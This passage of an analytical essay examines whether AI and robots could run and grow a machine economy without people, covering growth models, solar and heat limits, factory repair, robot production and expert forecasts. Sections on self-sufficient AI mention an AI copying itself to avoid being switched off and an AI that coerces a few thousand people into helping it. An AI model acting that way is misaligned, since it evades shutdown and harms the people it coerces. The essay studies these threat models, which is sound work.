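Input-output tables have worked well for more modest forecasts. According to Binder, Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed them, used them in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was within a couple of percentage points. But his forecast covered five years of fairly ordinary change in an economy run by people. Machinery's share of output did not have to rise sixteenfold, and human workers could deal with whatever the tables left out.

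The tables record purchases, so they miss the unplanned repairs, workarounds and favours between suppliers that keep factories running. Binder assumes that robots and AI can do all of this. If they can't, the von Neumann growth rate doesn't apply to any real economy. But the tables also include cabs for drivers, offices for managers and many other things that robots would not need. Binder argues that redesigning production around machines would make growth considerably faster, which is probably true if the machines can do the work.

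The calculation's reliance on averages is another weakness. It assumes that twice the inputs will produce twice the output, but the next mine or dam may be worse than the existing ones. Binder allows for poorer ores and finds that more expensive metals barely affect growth, since mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Chips could be a bigger problem. His equipment data are split into only about 70 broad industry groups, so chip factories get the same ratio of equipment to output as the rest of electronics. Chip factories are among the most expensive in the world and slow to build, so this average could hide a serious bottleneck. A test with separate figures for advanced chipmaking would be more informative than further refining the estimated cost of robots.

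Davidson and Hadshar note that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years when demand was high. But these industries were small and could draw workers, materials and money from the rest of the economy, which a whole economy cannot do.

Physical work might also take a long time to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines an economy in which computers can do the mental tasks but people still do the physical ones. If both kinds of task matter equally and neither the number of workers nor their productivity rises, output grows only half as fast as computing power. In the paper's example, computing power grows by about 22 per cent a year, and mental work can be automated after 11.5 years but physical work only after 92.

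The gap is so long because the example assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much computing power, and because it uses a low growth rate. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the capacity of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, the gap would shrink from 92 years to 22, even with the same assumption about physical work.

Binder replies that a few unautomated tasks would not stop rapid growth. If one task in 20 still needed people, everyone in the other jobs could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This works for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but not for one that depends on a few thousand specialists, such as keeping an advanced chip factory running, unless they can train many others.

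Limited natural resources could eventually slow growth even with full automation. Trammell and Korinek show that this depends on whether machines can substitute for a resource in fixed supply, such as land. If they can't, the resource eventually stops growth. If they can partly replace it, and the resource accounts for 5 per cent of production, output per machine falls slowly as the machines multiply. In the first example above, ten doublings would reduce each machine's output from 0.8 to 0.57 and the growth rate from 0.7 to 0.47. By then there would be a thousand times as many machines, so partial substitution would postpone the problem for a long time.

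None of these calculations gives the probability of rapid growth. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood". That seems correct, because Binder assumes full automation and works out what would follow. His results therefore cannot show whether or when full automation will arrive, or whether governments would allow it.

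Experts have disagreed widely about how likely rapid growth is. In an older debate, Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu gave a 65 per cent chance of growth at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade, while Matt Clancy gave 10 to 20 per cent. Binder's calculation should make people who already expect full automation more confident of rapid growth, but it gives little reason to change one's mind about whether full automation will happen.

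### Sunlight, land and waste heat

Trammell and Korinek put today's energy use at no more than one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Starting from that upper limit, energy use would take about 280 years to match the sunlight if it grew 3 per cent a year, and 14 years at Binder's rate of 0.59 a year.

Land would run out sooner. In a sunny place, a good solar panel averages about 40 watts per square metre over day and night. Covering all the world's land with them would supply about 6,000 terawatts, some 300 times what people use now, so a solar economy on land could double about eight times. Covering a tenth of the land would allow five doublings. Panels at sea could add more, though machines would have to build and maintain them in salt water and storms.

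Davidson and Hadshar suggest a much higher ceiling of 100 trillion robots, each using 100 watts, the same as a human body. Together the robots would use 10,000 terawatts, which is more than solar panels covering all the land could deliver and doesn't include any power for the factories. Binder's robots use about a kilowatt each.

Nuclear power needs little land, but it adds heat that the Earth would not otherwise receive. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat, and a nuclear plant also releases about two units of heat for every unit of electricity it generates. Solar panels on a tenth of the land would supply 600 terawatts. Supplying the same amount with nuclear power would release about 3.5 watts of heat for every square metre of the Earth's surface. That is close to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which would eventually warm the planet by about 3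 degrees.

Solar panels add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. But they are darker than desert sand, so they absorb more of it. If the sand reflects 35 per cent of the light and the panels reflect 10 per cent, covering a tenth of the land with panels would add roughly 1.5 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface.

The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so there is no sharp limit on how much heat machines could release. The Earth now absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. If machines added the same amount of heat, the absolute temperature would have to rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or 19 per cent, to radiate it away. The average surface temperature would rise from about 15 to about 70 degrees Celsius, even without further warming from water vapour. Some machinery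 could work in that heat, but people could not survive it. An economy that doubled every 1.2 years would go from the 3-degree level to this one in a little over seven years.

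## Repair and physical work

All the growth rates above assume that robots can do the manual work people do now, including repairs. Today's most automated factories run for hours, or at best weeks, before somebody has to come in. The humanoid robots that might replace those workers are still much slower than people.

### What people still do in automated factories

One machining company spent more than ten years trying to fully automate its production. According to an engineer who worked there, each automated cell had a robot, machine tools, a parts cleaner and a measuring machine, and often ran for six hours or more with nobody touching it. But once or twice a shift, an operator used a screwdriver to replace worn carbide inserts, which are the tools' cutting edges, and then spent 30 to 60 minutes getting the dimensions of the parts right again.

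Other interruptions were harder to predict. Long curls of metal tangled around the tools, and at worst somebody had to clear them every 15 minutes. Shavings got under a part and left it crooked. Dirt on a finished part caused a false measurement, so the machine adjusted itself to correct an error that didn't exist, and the next part or two were scrap. Once, the software lost the data for a whole run, and people had to measure 100 parts again.

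This is one engineer's recollection, but it helps explain why full automation is rare. The cells were more productive than manual machining and the company was making a lot of money, so it could afford to leave the last few jobs to people. A machine economy would have to automate those jobs too. If 1,000 such cells each needed a 15-minute visit every six hours, the visits would take 1,000 hours a day, which is full-time work for 125 people.

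An AI that could watch a cell and control its robot arm might do most of these jobs, and once it had solved a problem in one cell, every other cell could use the solution. But new kinds of fault would keep appearing, and the work of solving them would stay manageable only if the number of new kinds per factory fell faster than the number of factories rose.

Engineers call a factory that runs with nobody inside a "lights-out" factory. The best-known belongs to FANUC, a Japanese company that uses robots to make robots. Reeman Robotics' *Dark Factories* says it has reportedly run unattended for up to 30 days at a time, though Reeman itself sells robots. FANUC still employs about 10,000 people, including those who design and service the machines. At Philips's razor factory in the Dutch town of Drachten, which had 128 robot arms in 2012, several dozen people worked each shift.

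Wikipedia's *Lights out (manufacturing)* says that few factories run unattended all the time, and that machining usually needs people to remove finished parts and set up new ones. According to IMTS, an American manufacturing trade show, unattended production works best for large numbers of nearly identical products. It also needs skilled staff to plan and maintain it, and a fault that nobody catches quickly can be expensive.

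### Keeping a data centre running

If everybody left a data centre, it would probably lose electricity long before all its computers broke down. When the grid fails, batteries supply power for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the generators typically have fuel for a day or two. Tightly packed AI servers can also overheat within minutes if the cooling pumps stop.

The computers themselves fail slowly. Backblaze, a storage company that publishes its failure records, had about 300,000 hard drives in 2024, and 1.57 per cent of them failed that year, or about a dozen a day. AI chips fail more often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, 220 of them caused by faulty chips or their memory. If every one of those faults required a new chip, Meta would have to replace about 9 per cent of the chips each year.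 Without replacements, half the chips would still work after seven years, provided the failure rate didn't rise with age.

Microsoft has shown that most servers can run for two years with nobody near them. In 2018 it sealed 855 servers in a steel cylinder full of nitrogen and sank it off Orkney. After two years six had failed, compared with eight out of 135 in a similar group on land. Microsoft suspects that the nitrogen and the absence of people to knock things both helped. But the cylinder received its electricity through a cable from the shore, so we can learn little from the experiment about how long a whole data centre could run unattended.

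Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that a typical data centre of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, around half of them contractors. Much of the hardware work is replacing faulty modules, which should suit robots fairly well. Repairing the modules is harder, but that happens elsewhere, if the manufacturer repairs them at all.

The power supply needs heavier work. GE's maintenance guide for its large gas turbines recommends inspecting the hottest parts after about 24,000 hours and a major overhaul after 48,000, or roughly three and five and a half years of continuous running. Crews open the casing, remove worn blades and send them to specialised workshops. American nuclear plants shut down every 18 to 24 months to refuel, according to the US Energy Information Administration, and hundreds of extra workers come in for about a month. Power lines can need repair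 after any storm, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about 120,000 people who install and repair them. Machines that took over a working power system might therefore have a year or more before the next big overhaul, but they would have to supply fuel and repair fallen lines straight away.

### The labour condition

A population of robots can sustain itself only if each robot, over its working life, does more work than it takes to make and repair it. The work of making it includes a share of the mining, smelting and other work behind its parts. If we measure everything in hours of human work, the condition is

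sW > C + (W ÷ F) × R

where

- W is the number of hours the robot works in its life;
- s is its speed compared with a person's;
- C is the work it takes to make the robot, including the upstream share;
- F is the average number of working hours between failures;
- R is the work that each repair takes, including making the spare parts.

If the whole price of Binder's $30,000 robot went on supply-chain wages of $30 an hour, C would be 1,000 hours. Suppose the robot works 30,000 hours over five years and each repair takes 20 hours. MERICS's *UBTech* reports that the Chinese manufacturer UBTech said in January 2026 that its latest Walker S2 humanoids were at most half as efficient as human workers. If we assume the robot works at half human speed, it supplies the equivalent of 15,000 hours of human work.

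| Hours between failures | Repairs in a lifetime | Hours used by manufacture and repair | Hours left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 1,600 | 13,400 |
| 100 | 300 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| 43 | about 700 | about 15,000 | about 0 |
| 20 | 1,500 | 31,000 | −16,000 |

Each repair uses up everything a robot produces in 40 hours, so a robot that fails every 20 hours takes the work of two robots to keep going. Even if it cost nothing to make, it would have to run for at least 40 hours between failures to make up for its repairs.

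Lee argues that a robot would not be economically viable if it had to return to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. In this example, a robot that fails weekly uses about 6,200 of its 15,000 hours, so it could still sustain itself unless each factory trip and repair together took more than about 54 hours of work. A robot can therefore be a poor commercial product and still meet the labour condition.

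Meeting the condition is only a minimum. The hours left over have to cover all the other work in the economy, such as running chip factories and repairing power lines. Spare hours also cannot make up for a repair that no robot can do.

Industrial robot arms probably meet the condition easily, since their makers commonly quote tens of thousands of hours between failures. There is much less evidence about humanoids. The American company Figure reported in 2025 that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. The forearm, which packs motors and cables into a small space, was the part that failed most often. In the example above, a robot has to work 2,000 hours just to make up for the work that went into building it, so the BMW trial was too short to show whether humanoids meet the condition.

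### How quickly factories could make robots

Even good robots would be of limited use if there were too few of them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. The report warns against extrapolating this growth because it started from a tiny base and the robots couldn't yet do much useful work, so most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. The mature robotic arm industry makes about 570,000 arms a year, and its production takes around eight years to double.

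The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers each year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids if no other industry bought any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. But reducers don't need the extreme precision of computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output ten- to thirtyfold by 2030.

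A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, and could take as little as six to nine. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, although converting a car factory can take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require between 40,000 and 120,000 workers and about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's Texas factories.

If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière consider producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume people build and run the factories throughout. Capable robots could speed this up, but only after the first few waves of production had put enough of them to work.

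Production has kept growing quickly since then. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the year so far, according to HumanoidMegaHub, a site that follows the industry. That is still a small workforce. If every humanoid from 2025 and 2026 worked day and night at half a person's speed, they would do the work of about 120,000 full-time workers. The United States alone has about 6 million people in installation, maintenance and repair jobs.

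### The dispute over hands

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, doubts that humanoid robots will ever do general manual work. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he writes that nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industrial use. Most robot hands are still either suction cups or two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s.

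Brooks objects mainly to how companies train humanoids. Figure and Tesla rely largely on videos of people using their hands, which show movement but not force or touch. The human hand has about 17,000 light-touch receptors, according to Fortune's (2025) account of his argument. Brooks accepts that machine learning transformed speech recognition and image labelling, but he points out that engineers had first worked out which parts of the signal to give the learning system. By contrast, the humanoids mostly don't collect touch data.

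Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial reason to be sceptical of humanoids. But he has built humanoids since 1992 and sold thousands of them to factories, which gives his view of their hands some weight.

Cotra thinks that robots are limited more by poor control of their bodies than by the bodies themselves. Binder likewise argues that an AI capable of cognitive work could also do physical work, because the machinery it would need is relatively straightforward to build. People who work with little sense of touch provide some evidence for this. People with numb fingertips are clumsy but can still pick up most objects, and some amputees farm and weld with a two-pronged metal hook that gives them almost no sense of touch. Denain and Rivière add that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

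Letting a person control the robot is one way to separate the two explanations. If the person can do the job through the robot's body, the body is good enough and only the AI needs to improve. People have cooked and folded laundry through humanoids, though slowly. But at a training centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, a novice using a headset and hand controllers might get one usable movement in 300 attempts, and an experienced trainer one in 50, according to Reuters' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026). Those trainers have human intelligence, so better AI alone may not fix the problem. However, some of the difficulty could come from the controllers, which an AI connected directly to the motors would not need.

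Factories can also be designed so that robots don't need good hands. In AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation*, Drexler calls it cartoonish to imagine humanoids simply replacing factory workers. Lee observes that a simpler, cheaper robot can often do 90 per cent of a task if a person puts the box of parts beside it. A new factory could deliver the parts by conveyor instead, and use connectors that a gripper can reach and plug in.

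Brooks is probably right that training on video alone won't produce human-like dexterity, but a machine economy could do most of its production without that dexterity. Repair is harder, because a technician may have to reach behind a panel and find a loose connector by feel, or thread a cable through a space designed for human arms. Machines that took over today's power stations and chip factories would face many such jobs, and could not redesign all the equipment before some of it broke down.

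### Robots in factories in late 2026

Companies have begun to put robots with arms into ordinary factories. In August 2025, AgiBot announced the sale of nearly 100 two-armed wheeled robots to a car-parts factory in Sichuan, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025). A year later, *China sends robots into the world to learn how to be human* (Rai, 2026) described thousands of humanoids going to logistics hubs, battery factories and other industrial sites.

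Much of this is still training or display. HumanoidMegaHub attributes most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 to theme parks, shops and public venues. Tang Wenbin, who runs a Chinese robotics company, told an industry panel in March that "a lot of what we see is dancing disguised as working", Reuters reports. According to Notebookcheck, conventional industrial robots are often faster, cheaper and more reliable in factories. It adds that the industry has about 500,000 hours of training data, against an estimated 100 million needed for truly capable robots.

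Some humanoids now help make other humanoids. UBTech opened a factory in Liuzhou in September 2026 that can produce a humanoid every ten minutes, according to People's Daily Online's *Des robots qui construisent des robots* (2026). TechRadar's *UBTech reveals world-first robot factory that can build an android* gives the factory's capacity as 10,000 a year and describes humanoids unloading materials there. At ten minutes each, 10,000 robots take less than 1,700 hours, so UBTech seems to be planning for roughly one shift a day. Kanchwala, in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, says the robots assist with manufacturing, testing and storage.

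Another Chinese manufacturer, PrimeBOT, raised its assembly capacity from 10 to 240 robots a day in 37 days, according to Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026). Xinhua also reports that the company went from its 5,000th humanoid to its 10,000th in two weeks, which would take more than 350 a day, so the figures are not quite consistent. Still, they suggest that final assembly can expand quickly when components are available.

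People still do much of the delicate work. A production line for humanoid robots opened in Foshan in March 2026 as China's first fully automated one, and driverless vehicles carry parts between its stations. But Xpert.Digital reports that workers there wire the sensitive electronics by hand and clamp each finished robot into its test harness, and that engineers adjust the workstations manually.

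## Running the whole system without people

Even highly dexterous robots would be useless without something to decide what they should do. That system would have to detect that a bearing is wearing out, have a replacement made, find a different steel when the usual one runs short, and change next month's production to match. People do this work in industry today, and early designs for self-copying machines mostly left it out. Von Neumann's controller, for instance, does little more than switch the constructor and copier on and off, because he assumed that nothing breaks and the parts never run out.

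### Why fixed automation is not enough

Planning is the most routine part of running a machine economy. It means deciding how much of each good to make and in what order, and ordinary software already does much of this for factories and power grids. Diagnosing faults is less routine. If a pump runs hot, the cause may be a dry bearing, a blocked pipe or a faulty thermometer, and each needs a different repair.

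Fixed automation follows rules that its designers wrote in advance, so it works as long as they foresaw the situation. A plant with 1,000 components that can each fail in one way has 1,000 possible single faults, about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three. Most of these combinations will never happen, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones will. Designers therefore usually add a final rule that shuts the machine down and calls a person.

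A supply failure can force the system to redesign its products. If copper ran short, the system might have to wind motors with aluminium, which conducts only about 60 per cent as well. The wire would need about 1.6 times the cross-section, so it would no longer fit the slots in the motor's core. A bigger core would need a bigger housing, and the joints would need different connectors because aluminium quickly forms an insulating oxide. Engineers could program this redesign in advance, but they could not program one for every possible shortage.

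When no known substitute works, the system has to invent one. A machine economy of constant size might delay this for centuries by mining fresh ore, but a growing one could not. Running without people also requires a controller that can handle situations nobody described to it. Large language models can do that to some extent, so the old engineering question of whether a system can run without people is now largely a question about AI.

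### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra calls AI systems and their chips, power plants, factories and robots self-sufficient if they "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died. By "indefinitely" she means until they approach hard physical limits. This definition is stricter than that of self-sustaining technology, which could stay the same size forever.

Coinlive reports that Buterin uses a similar test, in which an AI counts as artificial general intelligence if, given a robot body, it could continue civilisation by itself after all humans suddenly disappeared. He concedes that this is very hard to measure, but thinks it marks the change from a tool that relies on human input to a self-sufficient form of life.

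Buterin's test measures only ability, because it gives the AI a body. Cotra's test counts only existing machinery, so it also depends on how widely companies have adopted AI. She doubts that slow adoption would delay self-sufficiency by more than a couple of years. She argues that AI companies face little regulation, are already automating their own research, and could take over suppliers that moved too slowly. Earlier AI systems would also be in place throughout the industry by then, so companies could quickly replace them with better ones.

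*What will be left for us to work on?* gives a reason to expect a longer delay. It distinguishes improvements in AI models from the later stages of building products, getting people to try them and reorganising work around them. Even in software, companies had to develop coding agents, and programmers then had to learn to use them well. Cotra's figure of a couple of years is plausible for chip design and data centres. It seems optimistic for mines and power lines, which AI companies rarely own and whose equipment lasts for decades.

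An AI that copied its software to another computer would still depend on people. Yamakawa (2024) points out in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* that AI software can be almost independent of any particular machine but always has to run on some machine. Extra copies might protect the software against one owner switching it off, but each computer would still use electricity from a grid that people operate and would eventually need spare parts that people make.

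### Milestones on the way

Cotra has since broken the path to self-sufficiency into stages in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), which considers how much an industry's output would fall if people stopped working in it. So far, output would fall to zero in every major industry. Tractors and harvesters greatly increase what farmers can grow, but they would sit idle without people.

Suppose that an industry makes 100 units a year with people and AI working together, and that people without AI would make 30. Cotra's three milestones then look like this:

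| Milestone | What AI makes without people |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | More than 0 |
| Parity | More than 30 |
| Supremacy | More than 100 |

At the supremacy milestone, human involvement only hinders the work, as it now does in chess. Cotra applies the milestones both to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI.

Adequacy in production is a weaker condition than self-sufficiency, which requires machines to make every essential part at least as fast as it wears out. If 9 per cent of the stock of chips failed each year and machines working alone could replace only 2 per cent of the stock, production would be adequate, but the stock would still halve in about ten years.

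In April 2026, Cotra thought AI research was close to adequacy but had probably not reached it. She expected progress to stop within weeks if AI agents replaced all the researchers. She was not sure, and noted that people might not notice when AI reached adequacy, because nobody would hand research over to AI that was only just adequate. She expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year.

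In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that the AIs that emerged from this process could probably learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking, from far less data. Reaching the production milestones would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and making enough robots for it to operate. Her critics disagree most with this step from research to production.

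### Ten years or fifty

In her debate with Lee, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and elsewhere she says it might come within five. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

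Lee and Cotra disagree less about AI's intelligence than these dates suggest. Lee has said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he expects there to be too few capable robots for it to use. Cotra thinks existing robots are limited mainly by poor control, so she counts their rising production as the start of a trend. Lee thinks the trend has not begun, because the robots' hands and durability are too poor and their repair costs too high. Once a prototype can match a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion robots.

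How long that takes depends mainly on how fast production doubles. If factories make R robots a year and production grows at a steady rate g, the time they take to make N robots is

years = ln(1 + gN ÷ R) ÷ g

The table starts from 50,000 robots a year, roughly the present output of humanoids, and ignores robots that wear out.

| Production doubles every | Years to make 100 million robots |
|---|---|
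| 6 months, as humanoids did recently | 6 |
| 1 year | 10 |
| 2 years, as solar panels did when demand was high | 19 |
| 8 years, as industrial robot arms do | 60 |

Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million robots therefore implies that production doubles every one to two years, which is not pessimistic. Most of his 50-year estimate must come from the wait for a robot worth mass-producing and from the jobs that robots still couldn't do.

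Lee bases his caution on experience. Six years before the debate, he watched a four-mile-an-hour delivery robot made by Starship and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. They still aren't, though he can't say exactly why. Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99 per cent of situations correctly ten years ago, but it proved very hard to predict how long they would take to reach 99.99 per cent. Starship is weak evidence for caution, since Lee suspects that low profits held it back, and AI companies have far more money at stake. Waymo is a better comparison, because a machine economy would also have to handle rare cases.

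Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of these leftover tasks at once. Forethought expects physical work to be automated later than cognitive work, partly because robots improve more slowly. It estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years.

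Cotra also considers a route that needs few robots, in which superintelligent AI designs microscopic machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it could take decades. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) explains that such disagreements are hard to settle because forecasters have studied how capable AI might become, but hardly anyone has worked out how difficult particular technologies would be for it to build. Epoch AI proposes choosing a technology, stating what the AI can do and estimating how long the AI would take to build it. The only public example it knows of is Binder's design for fast-growing solar power. Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for an unstaffed chip industry.

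Cotra and Lee would both watch the number and quality of humanoid robots. Cotra would move her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years, or if automation of any kind failed to take over more of AI production. Lee gives less weight to specialised robots because he expects people to keep working beside them. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even unimpressive ones, would suggest he was wrong. Humanoid shipments have grown quickly in 2026, but most of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues. This growth should change Lee's view a little, though it is almost no evidence about repair costs.

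Other forecasts fall between theirs. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He also expects AI to control robots well enough by 2027 to fold laundry at roughly human speed, which would be an early test of Cotra's view that better control matters most.

Yamakawa, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, gives a much longer estimate of more than a century without human help, but it deserves little weight. He used ChatGPT to help compile a list of 21 technologies, from self-repair and energy supply to ethical judgement. Language models then rated how difficult each would be for AI with full human help, with remote help, and with no help on Earth or in space, on a scale from 1 (a few months to several years) to 5 (possibly more than a century).

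In four of the five runs, the ratings rose as human help decreased. In the other, one of two runs with Google's Gemini, the order was reversed for every technology, so AI working alone in space had the easiest task. Opposite answers from the same model are better evidence that the ratings are unreliable than that the reversal is a real insight. The preprint suggests it might be one because temperatures near Earth vary little, but surface temperatures in low Earth orbit can swing by more than 200 degrees Celsius between sunlight and shade, and the preprint itself lists temperature changes as a leading cause of faults in space.

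The preprint also dates every run to July 2023, months before Google released Gemini, and the English version of its ChatGPT prompt describes the Earth and space cases in identical words. Yamakawa warns against trusting the predictions too much. The list is still a useful inventory of what a self-sustaining system has to do, but the ratings are very weak evidence of when one might exist.

### How many people AI still needs

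Cotra thinks weaker milestones than full self-sufficiency may matter more for policy, especially how many people AI still needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today. She wants researchers to track whether that number falls to a million, 100,000 or 1,000, because an AI that needed only a few thousand people might be able to find that many willing to help, or coerce that many.

Lee expects that at least a decade before robots can replace everyone, an AI could make all the high-level decisions while people wearing cameras and earpieces carried out its instructions. He doubts that people would put up with this, and thinks the system would need tens of millions of them. When Cotra asks whether millions of robots could reduce that to thousands, he says no, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of its work, that person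 has to be in Chile.

This is a good reason to expect the number of people to fall more slowly than the amount of human work. Suppose that 30 million people now do the work and robots take over 99.9 per cent of it. The rest would fill only 30,000 jobs. But covering one post day and night takes four or five people, so if the supply chain had 50,000 sites that each needed somebody present at all times, it would need at least 200,000 people, most of them with almost nothing to do.

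The number of people needed also depends on whom we count. Cotra asks how many people could drop dead today without affecting the AIs. By that test, farmers and doctors would count as necessary, because chip factory staff need food and medical care. Counting only people who work directly in AI's supply chain would give a much lower number.

### What AI could do by late 2026

The clearest evidence on long tasks comes from software. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a time horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By then the test was nearly too easy for the models, and the 95 per cent confidence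 interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts AI time horizons of years or even decades by the end of 2026. The prediction covers only software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check and require little original thought.

A model with a long time horizon can still be unreliable. If the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour of work, a model that succeeds half the time at 12-hour tasks succeeds 99 per cent of the time only at tasks of about ten minutes. A model that succeeds half the time at tasks of ten working years reaches 99 per cent only at tasks of about seven weeks. The assumption of constant risk is too pessimistic where the model can notice and correct its mistakes, as it often can in software, but it is more realistic for mistakes that destroy a transformer or flood a mine.

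METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace. METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

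Doubling the pace takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

pace of discovery = constant × √(labour × computing power)

Progress comes from bigger training runs as well as better algorithms, so she estimates that researchers must be discovering better algorithms two to three times as fast. With the same computing power, that takes four to nine times as much labour. Because ideas also get harder to find, her final estimate is roughly ten times as much labour, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report.

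The same formula suggests that physical research would speed up less. If engineers spent more of their time waiting for furnaces and test wafers, labour might have an exponent of a quarter instead of a half, and ten times as much labour would make discovery only 1.8 times as fast.

METR's estimate has quickly changed forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, and give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. This matters a lot for Cotra's forecast of self-sufficiency, since in her account automated research leads to automated production, but much less for Lee's, which depends on robots.

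A speed-up in AI research measures how much AI adds to people's work, so even a tenfold speed-up doesn't show that the research has reached adequacy, meaning that it could continue without people. A tractor greatly increases what a farmer can do, but it can't run a farm by itself. To test adequacy, a company would have to take its researchers off the work and see whether progress continued.

Tests based on paid work have a similar weakness. OpenAI built GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from many professions, with the help of hundreds of experts. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes such benchmarks as a flawed way to predict when AI will do whole jobs. The model is given a defined task and the files it needs, but an employee often has to work out what needs doing and remember past problems. In January 2026, Cotra wrote that AI agents still lagged behind people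 in long-term memory and learning on the job, and that the best model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit. Models have improved since then, but directing an economy also involves ordering stock and setting prices over many months, on a far larger scale.

Much of running a grid or a mine is desk work too. Grid operators watch screens, forecast demand and decide which power stations to run, while mining engineers plan where to dig and which machines to service. AI that can do long software projects could probably learn most of this, and it could practise on the simulators already used to train grid operators.

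An AI's performance on computer-based work is a poorer guide to how well it would handle faults in physical equipment, because the data it receives may be wrong. Dirt on a part was enough to cause false readings in the machining cells described earlier. An AI running a mine might have to send a robot underground to find out what happened, whereas a programmer's AI can rerun its code in seconds. Training in a simulator would only prepare the mine's AI for faults that the simulator's designers had thought of.

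## Engineered cells and molecular machines

A bacterium is a self-sustaining system about a thousandth of a millimetre long, far smaller than one made of robots, mines and chip factories would be. Many bacteria can live on water, a sugar and a few mineral salts, and some can use light and carbon dioxide in place of the sugar. They make every part of themselves from these simple chemicals, including the machinery that makes the parts. An engineered organism that could do the same might be the first artefact able to survive without its makers.

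### Why a cell needs no supply chain

A bacterium consists mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, with small amounts of phosphorus, sulphur and some metals. Compounds of these elements dissolve in water and drift to the cell, so it does not need to mine or transport raw materials.

Ribosomes make nearly all of a cell's proteins from the same 20 amino acids, so a new kind of protein usually needs only a new gene, while a new kind of machine part may need a new factory. The cell's parts list is therefore short, with about 4,000 genes in *E. coli*. The cell controls itself by switching genes on and off, so it needs no computer chips. It also needs no repair crew, because other cells replace those that die.

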